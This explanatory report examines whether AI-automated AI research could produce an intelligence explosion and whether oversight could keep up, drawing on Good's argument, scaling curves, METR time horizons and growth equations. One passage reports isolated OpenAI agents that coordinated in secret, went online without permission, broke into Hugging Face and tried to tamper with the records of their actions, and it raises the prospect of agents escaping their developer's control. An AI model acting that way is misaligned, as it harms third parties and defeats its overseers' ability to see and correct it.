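# Runaway AI progress from capability scaling, and whether oversight could check it

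## The argument and the terms it uses

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have grown steadily more capable as developers put more computing power, data and research into building them. AI systems now do a good deal of that research, all of which people used to do. Anthropic, one of the leading developers, reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its models wrote more than 80% of the code it added to its codebase that May. Some researchers think this could turn steady progress into a runaway, in which AI systems build better AI systems faster than people can follow. Others expect the process to run short of ideas, chips or time. This report considers whether such a runaway could happen and whether human oversight could check it.

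The argument that it could happen, and that oversight would fail, has five premises.

1. AI systems become more capable as the inputs to them grow, and this will carry them to the point where they can do AI research.
2. AI research then feeds on itself. Better systems do more and better research, which produces better systems.
3. Limits inside research, such as harder problems, scarce chips or tasks that machines cannot do, do not stop the loop before AI is far beyond human ability.
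4. Delays outside the laboratory, in building, testing, approving and adopting things, do not slow the effects enough for society to adjust.
5. Oversight does not improve as fast as capability, so nobody can correct the result.

If the first three premises are true, AI systems' capabilities will grow very fast. If the fourth is also true, that growth will affect the wider world, and if the fifth is true as well, the result will be a loss of control. The argument needs all five premises, so it is less likely to hold than any one of them. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the conclusion only about a 33% chance of coming true by this route.

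### Good's argument and the step it skips

The best-known early version of the argument comes from the statistician I. J. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good reasoned, such a machine "could design even better machines", and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, leaving human intelligence far behind. Good thought it more likely than not that people would build one before 2000, and that it would be the last invention they needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

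That proviso is an early form of the fifth premise, and people who quote the passage tend to drop it. The philosopher David Chalmers ends the quotation just before it in *The Singularity* (2010). In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vernor Vinge, the science-fiction writer who popularized the word "singularity", complained that Good had captured the essence of the runaway but had not pursued "its most disturbing consequences". Vinge thought such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

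The argument has a gap, despite the word "unquestionably". If people design the first ultraintelligent machine, and it is better than people at designing machines, then it can design one better than itself. That reasoning is sound, but it doesn't establish how much better the next machine will be, and an explosion depends on that. Chalmers calls the missing assumption the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

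The thesis could easily be false. Chalmers imagines a 10% gain in intelligence that makes possible only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Every machine in that series is better than its maker, as Good said, yet intelligence never rises more than about 21% above its starting level. If each generation gained a full 10% instead, the fiftieth would have more than a hundred times the starting intelligence. Good's premises are consistent with both cases. Chalmers adds that intelligence might have a ceiling, or that more intelligent systems might not be better designers.

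Good also gave no reason to expect each round to be quick. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the time from one improved system to the next the *generation time*. If it were ten years, those fifty generations would take five centuries. To get a rapid sequence, Chalmers also has to assume that machines beyond the human level will run on hardware much faster than our own, and even then he commits only to "within decades".

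In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) observe that writers often treat full automation of AI research as enough for an explosion, and cite Good as an example. In their models it may not be enough, because ideas may become harder to find or a scarce input may hold back further improvement.

### The 2026 statement

The fullest recent attempt to close the gap is a September paper by Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Its more than twenty authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, along with OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. The Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy published it, and the authors wrote in a personal capacity, according to Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*.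 Several of them work for the companies in question, so they can see evidence that outsiders cannot, but their employers gain when investors believe that AI is about to transform everything.

Chan and colleagues describe a growing workforce of AI researchers, rather than Good's single machine designing its successor. AI systems that are good at research increase the effective number of researchers, who build better systems, which increase the number again. They estimate that once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs, one leading company's chips could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ. The paper concentrates on software because a better program can be used in the research immediately, whereas better chips usually require years of factory work and construction.

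The paper then considers four frictions that could slow this loop: diminishing returns, shortages of computing power and data, tasks that resist automation, and slow steps such as long training runs. Its authors judge that the loop could overcome them, based on evidence they call preliminary and sometimes mixed. They warn that capabilities could advance faster than society can adapt, that people could lose control of the systems, and that whoever held the systems could escape the usual checks on power. They want governments to start preparing now.

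This thesis is more cautious than some of the coverage implied. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, wrote that self-improving models "will create" an explosion, though the same article later says the authors think it far from certain. Chan and colleagues come close to asserting only the first of the premises, since they expect AI to automate most AI research within a few years. They say "could" about the second and third. On the fourth, they concede that even superhuman systems might not speed up technology much, because experiments and supply chains take time. On the fifth, they describe the reliable use of AI for oversight as an unsolved problem, but they do not predict that it will stay unsolved. Their case for urgency relies heavily on how high the stakes are.

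### Five terms that people run together

Of these terms, *recursive self-improvement* varies most in meaning. Anthropic reserves it for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and says that this has not happened yet. Ord uses it for everything from cases where people still do almost all the work to cases where AI does all of it, and includes improvements that soon stall. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), the loop can run through a whole research organisation of AI agents, people, automated tests and data centres, as long as the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for the next. The term therefore doesn't require a single program that rewrites itself, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes the "self" as purely structural.

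In this report, "recursive self-improvement" means AI systems contributing to the development of better AI systems, whether or not people still take part. By this broad definition it is already under way, but that tells us little about where it leads.

*Full automation* of AI research means that AI systems do all of it. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish this from *automatability*, the point at which AI could make improvements at least as good as those human researchers could make for the same money. A company might keep employing people for years after that point, because of regulation or because it is slow to change.

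*Self-sustaining acceleration* is progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as researchers or chips. AI companies have been adding both every year, so fast progress alone is not evidence of it. The test would be whether progress still sped up if the number of staff and chips were held fixed. Full automation does not guarantee self-sustaining acceleration, since a fully automated laboratory would slow down if its problems got harder faster than its workers got better. The condition is usually stated as a requirement that the returns to research effort, written *r*, be above 1. Full automation is also not strictly necessary. In Cunningham and colleagues' simplest model of the loop, acceleration is possible even though a fixed human staff stays in the loop throughout.

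The two papers of September 2026 define *intelligence explosion* differently. Chan and colleagues mean a dramatic AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. Cunningham and colleagues mean that AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time. If AI progress sped up to twenty times its present pace, held that pace for a year and then levelled off, it would be an explosion under the first definition but not the second. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes a real system will reach infinity. The infinite curve is a property of certain equations, which may accurately describe part of a real process before they break down. The second definition is useful for sorting models, but no actual event could satisfy it.

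This report therefore uses the first sense. As a rough idea of the scale, fitting a year of progress into a month takes a twelvefold speed-up. A *software intelligence explosion* is one that happens on a fixed stock of chips. It requires self-sustaining acceleration, as Chan and colleagues point out, but self-sustaining acceleration could be too gradual to count as an explosion.

Chalmers notes that the argument does not need a general notion of intelligence. It needs only an ability that amplifies itself, such as programming. Other abilities then explode to the extent that they correlate with that one, and whether they do is a separate question for each. Runaway progress in programming might bring similar progress in mathematics but much less in medicine or good judgement.

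*Takeoff* is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human level. It is fast if it takes months or less and slow if it takes years or decades. Other writers use different cutoffs. Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the idea widely known, calls a takeoff fast only if it takes minutes, hours or days, as the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) notes in *Against the singularity hypothesis*.

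### How researchers measure inputs and capability

*Compute* means computing power. Training compute is used to build a model, experimental compute to test research ideas, and inference compute to run finished models. A *scaling law* is a fitted curve that relates a model's performance to its size and to the compute and data used to train it.

*Algorithmic efficiency* measures how little training compute it takes to reach a given level of capability. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the training compute needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 in seven years. *Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so a company that triples both has nine times as much effective compute.

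Capability is harder to measure. One common measure is the *time horizon*, the time a skilled human needs for tasks that an AI system completes half the time. Another is the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), a single score that the research group Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks. Cunningham and colleagues use the ECI for their estimates but warn that both measures have flaws.

### Two meanings of "unchecked"

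People who worry about "unchecked" AI progress may mean that no natural limit stops the growth, or that no person can correct the systems. Chan and colleagues use "unchecked" to describe both an explosion and AI systems acting in the world.

Taken literally, the first meaning describes nothing real, since computational and physical limits must eventually bind, as the same paper acknowledges. Thorstad recalls a famous 1960 model that projected world population to reach infinity by 2026. Forecasters now expect it to level off at around 11 billion by 2100. The claim worth arguing about is the more modest one that no limit binds until AI systems are already far beyond human ability.

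The second meaning is *loss of control*, in which AI systems act against human intentions in a way that people can no longer stop or correct. It usually results from *misalignment*, where an AI system pursues something other than what its developers or users intend. *Scalable oversight* means methods that let people, or weaker AI systems, judge and correct the work of more capable ones. The *capability gap*, how far the supervised system's ability exceeds its overseer's, makes this difficult.

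Runaway growth could happen with people still in charge. In one future that Anthropic sketches, AI does most of the work of AI development while people keep choosing the research directions and judging the results, and a company of 100 people does the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. No AI system has to disobey anyone for this to happen, although people might misuse such power.

Control over AI can also fail without runaway progress. In a 2026 incident that Chan and colleagues describe, OpenAI had about 1,200 of its internal agents working on cybersecurity tests, each supposedly isolated from the rest. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions. People found out and stepped in, so this was a breach of control rather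 than a lasting loss of it. It would have become a lasting loss if the agents had kept themselves running on machines beyond OpenAI's reach, which Chan and colleagues suggest more capable systems might manage.

So a good argument for or against the third premise would not show whether AI systems are safe or out of control.

### Who doubts which premise

The first premise had prominent doubters as recently as 2025. That year Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who had previously run Epoch AI, spoke with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel about the view that human-level AI would take another three decades. Anthropic thinks a stall is unlikely but still lists it as a possible future, because the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one might not come from more compute and data.

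Cunningham and colleagues doubt that the second premise holds yet in the strong form the argument needs. They roughly estimate that the loop is too weak to sustain an acceleration, though it is getting stronger. Thorstad disputes the third premise, arguing that good ideas become harder to find in nearly every field and that anyone who predicts AI will be the exception needs much better evidence than philosophers have offered.

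Chan and colleagues themselves make some of the best points against the fourth and fifth premises. They accept that slow physical experiments could give society more time and that AI could speed up safety research as well as capabilities.

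## What scaling curves show about future capability

Most of the evidence for the first premise comes from curves that plot AI systems' performance against the resources used to build them, or against the date. Where the points fall on a steady line, researchers extend it. How far to trust the extension depends a lot on how they measure performance.

### Compute and prediction error

The early scaling curves measured only *loss*, a number for how badly a language model predicts the next piece of text, which is the task it is trained on. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, found that loss falls as a power law in training compute, with an exponent of about 0.05. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, an 11% reduction, so halving the loss takes about a million times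 the compute.

Large increases in scale reduce a model's loss only slightly, but the regularity of the trends impressed people, since some of them held over a range of more than ten millionfold. A developer could train a few small models, fit a line to their losses and predict the loss of a far larger model before training it.

A scaling curve describes one way of training, and someone may find a better one. Kaplan and colleagues' fits implied that most extra compute should go into making models bigger. Two years later, Jordan Hoffmann, Sebastian Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind found in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. Their model Chinchilla was a quarter the size of DeepMind's earlier Gopher, was trained on more than four times as much text for about the same compute, and beat Gopher on most tests.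 Their formula also includes a constant for the loss that no amount of compute can remove, because text is partly unpredictable, so loss can't follow a pure power law indefinitely.

### From loss to the Epoch Capabilities Index

Loss is a poor proxy for what people want from a model. It averages the model's error over every word of a text, and most words are easy to predict. A model could get much better at mathematics while its loss barely changed, because proofs make up a tiny share of that text.

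On long tasks, steady improvement in a model's per-step accuracy can look like a sudden jump in ability or, for a long time, like no progress at all. Suppose a job takes 100 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes the job 37% of the time, while one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time finishes it 90% of the time.

Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, measure ability more directly. But each covers a narrow range, and it stops being informative once models score near 100%. Epoch AI built the ECI to get round this. From the pattern of scores, it estimates how capable each model is and how hard each benchmark is, so it can compare models that never took the same test. By spring 2026 the index combined 37 benchmarks, according to the writer Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*

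Cunningham and colleagues use Epoch's work to estimate how much effective compute a given gain in capability requires. The ECI rises by about 6.5 points for each e-fold increase in effective compute (a multiplication by about 2.7). A tenfold increase is 2.3 e-folds, so it adds about 15 points. Adding another 15 points takes another tenfold increase, or a hundredfold in all. As with loss, equal steps in capability require multiplying the inputs.

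Progress has been steady because the inputs have multiplied. Among the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect, training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and algorithmic efficiency about threefold. Effective compute therefore grows 12- to 15-fold a year, which should add 16 to 18 points a year on Epoch's capability index (ECI). The index gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, a score of 130. Todd cites an outside estimate of about 161, probably a little high, for Claude Mythos Preview of April 2026. The gain between them is about 17 points a year, in line with the prediction. If training compute stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, the formula would give only 7 points a year, so the pace of progress depends heavily on whether chips, power and data can keep up.

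One weakness of the formula is that almost no public figures exist for the training compute of models since 2024. Another is that it treats better algorithms and more compute as interchangeable, although Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that some algorithmic improvements help mainly at large scale. The measured pace of progress also depends on the choice of benchmarks. On Anthropic's own version of the index, Mythos Preview looked like six months of progress in about two, but outsiders who converted its score to Epoch's scale found that it was on trend. Todd thought the most likely explanations for the jump were chance and an unusually large training run.

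Whether the line is straight depends on the units. In their equations, Cunningham and colleagues define capability as the exponential of the ECI, so a tenfold rise in effective compute multiplies capability by about three million. The models and their scores are the same under either definition. As they point out, their test for self-sustaining acceleration also gives the same result on either scale, but arguments based on the shape of a chart depend on which scale is used.

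### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures capability in a unit that is easier to picture, the time a task takes a skilled professional. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each is self-contained, with a result that a program can score. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. For some tasks it uses estimates instead. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and staff check the runs for cheating. METR fits an S-shaped curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

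A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish them much faster. An agent's chance of success also varies between two-hour tasks, and is not 50% on each. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the problem, so they are closer to what a freelancer would need than to what someone who knew the project would.

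*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a revision with more long tasks, left that long-run figure unchanged at 196 days, but models released since 2024 have improved faster. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, and that the best public models had reached a horizon of 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

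Extending that line from 27 hours to a thousand working hours, about half a year of one person's full-time work, requires a 37-fold increase, or 5.2 doublings. At 3.6 months each, those doublings would take about 19 months and end in mid-2028.

An error in the starting point matters less than one might expect. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's results and found that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the spread between people, could multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The table shows the effect of applying an error of that size to the 27-hour figure, and then of using the old doubling time.

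| Horizon in November 2026 | Doubling time | Months to 1,000 hours | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 hours | 3.6 months | 19 | mid-2028 |
| 12 hours | 3.6 months | 23 | autumn 2028 |
| 62 hours | 3.6 months | 14 | early 2028 |
| 27 hours | 7 months | 36 | late 2029 |

A large mistake about today's models shifts the date by four or five months, while a return to the old trend delays it by a year and a half. The extrapolation depends mainly on the recent pace lasting, which depends on compute, data and research continuing to grow as they have.

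Extending the trend also assumes that each doubling in task length adds the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, difficulty rose regularly with length, which is mildly reassuring for extending the trend from 27 hours. But the tasks were all far shorter than 1,000 hours, and difficulty could level off or rise more steeply at greater lengths.

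The 27-hour figure covers tasks with checkable answers, but AI research also involves a lot of judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Measured horizons on real work can also be far shorter than projected. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons projected from ECI scores with figures from inside OpenAI and Google, and found the projections 33 and 41 times too long at 80% success.

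A 50% success rate may also be too low for a system working alone. According to Todd, Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of 12 hours or more at 50% success, but only about one hour at 80%. METR considers the trends at the two success rates very similar. If so, requiring more reliability delays when systems reach a given horizon but doesn't change how fast the horizon grows.

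### Why the measurements are getting harder

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) said last winter that the tasks behind its original time-horizon estimates mostly took people eight hours or less, and that models could complete nearly all of even the expanded set. When a model fails so few tasks, there is little data to show where its limit lies, and the estimate becomes imprecise. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported an estimate for Opus 4.6 of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

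The November update uses longer tasks, which helps for now, but somebody has to time people doing them. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that getting two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take over 3,200 hours and easily cost more than a million dollars. At the same rates, 50 tasks of 1,000 hours would take 100,000 hours of skilled work and cost more than $30 million. Each attempt would take half a year, during which the length of task that models can complete would double once or twice more. If models do reach 1,000 hours on schedule, it seems quite likely that nobody will be able to confirm it by METR's present method.

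ErnestScribbler points to another problem that grows with task length. METR averages only the successful human attempts. Accounting for failures raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, which suggests that the published figures may understate the models. A bias that changed with difficulty would be worse, because it would distort the trend. For example, if METR's strongest people tended to do the hardest tasks, those tasks would look shorter than they are. Outsiders do not have the data to check whether such a bias exists.

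### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Kaplan's and Hoffmann's curves describe pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Since 2024 developers have also put more and more compute into *reinforcement learning* and *longer reasoning*. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. Longer reasoning uses compute after training, when the model writes out intermediate steps, sometimes thousands of words, before it answers.

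OpenAI's first model built around both reinforcement learning and longer reasoning before answering was o1, in September 2024. OpenAI's charts showed that each time the compute for either was multiplied by a given factor, the model's accuracy in a mathematics contest rose by roughly the same amount. Returns therefore diminished from the start, as they do with pretraining. The dispute since then has been over whether returns are now diminishing faster than that.

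Some evidence suggests that gains from scaling can level off. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), Devvrit Khatri, Lovish Madaan and colleagues ran experiments that used more than 400,000 hours of processor time. As reinforcement learning went on, a model's success rate followed an S-shaped curve, and different training recipes levelled off at different ceilings. However, some levelling-off is built into the measure, because a success rate cannot exceed 100%. When a model stops improving on one set of problems, its developer can also move on to harder ones.

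The broader trends give more support to the first premise. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (August 2025), reviewed a year in which developers had greatly scaled up reinforcement learning. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that this would bring eight-hour horizons by then, but it had not. Progress was perhaps 50% faster than its historical rate, with a doubling time of about 135 days in 2025 compared with 210 previously, but there were no very large jumps.

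*METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, predicted that this faster pace would fall back in 2026 or 2027. Reinforcement learning had started from a tiny share of training compute, so developers could multiply it for a while without adding much to the total. Once it made up a sizeable share, they would have to multiply the whole compute budget to get the same effect. Commenters thought the slowdown was already visible at 80% success, where the trend after OpenAI's o3 model of 2025 seemed to have returned to its earlier slope.

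The predicted slowdown had not shown up by November 2026, though the argument for it makes sense. A doubling time of 3.6 months is almost exactly the fast pace that the post called temporary. The prediction could still prove right in 2027.

That pace does not show whether returns are high, because heavy spending can also produce rapid progress. Telling the two apart would require figures on how much compute goes into reinforcement learning, and Cunningham and colleagues note that scaling laws for reinforcement learning remain largely unpublished. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks that some of the recent speed-up came because progress had become easier, citing reinforcement learning as an example. If so, returns rose for a time.

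The gains are also uneven. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found an acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers have targeted both fields, and computers can check the answers, as reinforcement learning requires. Epoch AI found no similar acceleration on a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems that models attempted without outside tools, though it had little earlier data for comparison.

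*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested models that had to answer without writing out any reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about three minutes under this condition, and such horizons have doubled only about once a year since 2019. METR's horizons are in hours, but METR uses software tasks with tools instead of questions, so written reasoning doesn't explain the whole gap. Still, the underlying models seem to have improved much more slowly than METR's headline trend. Much of the rest seems to come from longer reasoning and tool use, which take compute every time someone uses the model.

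### How the forecasts have fared

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known early version of the argument from scaling curves in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He wrote that OpenAI's models had gone from the level of a preschooler to that of a bright high-school student between 2019 and 2023. By extending the trends in compute and algorithms, he projected roughly another 100,000-fold increase in effective compute by the end of 2027, and therefore another jump in capability of similar size. He concluded that models could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by then.

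The forecast has a year left to run, and its estimate of inputs looks good so far. If effective compute has grown 12- to 15-fold a year since GPT-4 came out in March 2023, it will have grown 100,000-fold some time in 2027. The inference from inputs to abilities was always weaker, because comparing models to schoolchildren is not a measurement. Models can now do many programming tasks that take a skilled person days, and such tasks make up much of a research engineer's job. But models are still bad at designing evaluations, which is also part of research.

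Most people underestimated recent AI progress. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts. The public and superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still predicted too little progress, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had expected faster progress than most, but he predicted that models would score only 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, and they reached 94% by September.

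Forecasters who trusted the trend have done better on the time horizon. In January 2026 Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a range from about 15 to 40. This was slightly above what the trend since 2019 implied. By March, after the result for Opus 4.6, her forecast felt "much too conservative" to her. The best public figure in November was 27 hours. The tasks had changed, so the match may be partly luck, but her original forecast was closer than her view in March. The leap that some expected on this measure in 2025 did not happen, and neither, so far, has the slowdown that others expected in 2026.

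This record is evidence for the first premise. It is weaker evidence for predictions of which abilities will arrive and when, as Todd's wrong forecast on FrontierMath shows, and it covers only a few years in which spending grew enormously.

### From steady progress to a runaway

On Cunningham and colleagues' figures, how fast the ECI rises depends on the percentage growth rates of training compute and algorithmic efficiency. If both rates stay the same, the ECI gains the same number of points every year, which is steady progress rather than a runaway. Progress slows if the rates fall, and it speeds up only if at least one of them rises.

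An intelligence explosion on a fixed stock of chips would require much faster algorithmic progress. For the ECI to gain a year's worth of points in a month with constant training compute, algorithmic efficiency would have to grow 12- to 15-fold in that month. It now grows about threefold a year, so this would be 27 to 30 times its current exponential growth rate. Nothing in the scaling curves so far implies such an acceleration.

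Runaway progress would require the feedback loop of the second premise, which evidence for the first premise only partly supports. METR's November report on AI research at Anthropic strongly persuaded Davidson that AI would soon automate AI research, but moved him only moderately towards expecting explosive progress once that happens.

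## When AI research would speed itself up

If AI companies stopped adding staff and chips and handed all their research to AI systems, each improvement would give them more and better AI researchers. But the next improvement would be harder to find. Most analyses of an intelligence explosion weigh these two effects with an equation that economists developed to describe research by people.

### The growth equation

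Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, trace the equation to the economist Charles Jones, who proposed it in 1995 to describe productivity growth. In the form that Chan and colleagues use, it is

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software, E is the amount of research labour, and dA/dt is the speed at which A rises. Chan and colleagues leave out compute and data for simplicity. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, which is easier to interpret:

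growth rate of A = E^λ / A^β

The exponent λ measures how much faster research goes when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers improve the software twice as fast. Economists usually assume λ is at most 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work and some steps have to wait for others. At λ = 0.5, doubling the staff raises the pace by only 41%. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the percentage rate at which the same staff improve the software halves each time its quality doubles.

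In a field where people do all the research and their number grows by a steady percentage each year, extra labour raises the growth rate of A and harder problems lower it. The two effects balance when A grows λ/β times as fast as labour. That ratio is r, the returns to research effort. If r is 2 and labour grows by 10% a year, the software improves by about 20% a year. r is also the number of times A doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If the number of researchers stops growing, the software still improves, but by a smaller percentage each year.

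Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If better software halves the computing needed to run an AI researcher, the same chips can run twice as many, so E is proportional to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so every improvement raises it if λ is greater than β (r is above 1) and lowers it if r is below 1.

A toy model in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) makes the same point without algebra. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and it takes two papers to double the efficiency of the software. After two months, the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, they take three months and four and a half months. Progress slows even though the workforce doubles each time. But if the second doubling takes only three papers,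 and each later one takes half as many again as the one before, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.1 months and so on. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up as long as each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the one before.

### Seventeen months to a tenfold pace

Chan and colleagues use the equation to estimate how quickly progress could accelerate after full automation. They set λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, the averages of central estimates that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill published in 2025 for three fields of AI. This makes r about 1.39. The growth rate is proportional to A^0.39, so each doubling of A multiplies the rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31. Each doubling therefore takes about 76% as long as the one before.

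For the first doubling they use 4.5 months, an estimate of how quickly better software now doubles training efficiency. A tenfold increase in the growth rate takes log₂(10)/0.39 doublings, or about 8.5, which they round up to nine. The total time is

4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

At that point, progress that takes a year at today's pace would take about five weeks. The table compares this case with two others that start from the same first doubling. The column for r = 0.7 uses λ = 1 and β = 1.43.

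| Months taken | r = 1.39 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Third doubling | 2.6 | 4.5 | 8.2 |
| Fifth doubling | 1.5 | 4.5 | 14.8 |
| Seventh doubling | 0.9 | 4.5 | 26.7 |
| Ninth doubling | 0.5 | 4.5 | 48.5 |
| All nine | 17 | 40.5 | 176 |

When r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last. Nine doublings still make the software 512 times better, but they take more than 14 years, and the ninth alone takes four.

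Even in the accelerating case, most of the speed-up comes late. In the first year A doubles between three and four times, compared with 2.7 times at a constant pace. The last four doublings then take a total of just over three months. Someone who tracked progress with today's imprecise measures for the first six months after full automation might well not notice the acceleration.

Progress that eventually fades can also be fast at first. Forethought works through a case where r = 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month instead of 4.5. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so the software improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year before progress slows further. Effective compute today grows less than that, 12- to 15-fold a year, even with the growth in chips included. So r determines whether an acceleration lasts, but the speed of the first year depends heavily on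 the initial pace, and therefore on how much research labour automation adds.

### Millions of AI researchers

The estimate that one company could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers is based on OpenAI's capacity, which Chan and colleagues put at about 10 trillion tokens a day. Tokens are the fragments of words that language models read and write. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens on average in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues treat as one researcher's working day. Dividing the daily capacity by 500,000 gives 20 million researchers. They allow for an error of about tenfold in either direction, so the range is 2 million to 200 million.

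The calculation assumes that an AI system as good as an expert would cost about as much to run as today's systems. It might cost far more at first. Longer reasoning improves a model's answers, so the first systems to match experts may do so by using enormous amounts of compute on each task. Forethought considers a system that has to think for thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one second. Ten million copies of it would do the work of only a few thousand people. If running costs were a thousand times higher, Chan and colleagues' 20 million would likewise fall to 20,000, which is still more than any AI company employs.

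Running costs would then fall, though estimates of how fast vary widely. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that the price of a given level of performance has fallen 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the task. Part of this comes from cheaper hardware and part from spending more on training to make a model cheaper to run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses an estimate meant to isolate the effect of better algorithms, which is only about 3.2-fold a year. A thousandfold reduction would take about six years at that rate, compared with about one year at 900-fold.

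Two further assumptions make the workforce look larger. The estimate assumes that all 10 trillion tokens OpenAI could generate would go to research, though the company needs some of them to serve its customers. It also measures the workforce by how much the models write in a day's run, but a model can write 500,000 tokens without achieving what a good researcher would.

Greater numbers of researchers may also not make up for a lack of talent. Tadepalli gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The growth equation implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford. This seems implausible, and if it is wrong, millions of mediocre AI researchers might achieve much less than the equation predicts.

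The 17-month calculation starts from today's pace, which a few thousand people at each leading company help to set, and assumes that full automation brings no immediate jump. It does not use the workforce estimate. If the workforce suddenly became a thousand times larger, progress would be about 16,000 times faster under the equation with λ = 1.40, and the first doubling would take around 12 minutes. Nobody expects a speedup that large, and Forethought guesses that the extra labour might shorten the doubling time from six months to one or two.

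Chan and colleagues accept that the equation may not work for very large amounts of labour. Economists have checked it against growth of a few percent a year, and some problems have to be solved in sequence however many researchers there are. Starting from today's pace avoids the absurd jump, but it may be too cautious. If the first doubling took one month, nine doublings would take less than four months with the same exponents.

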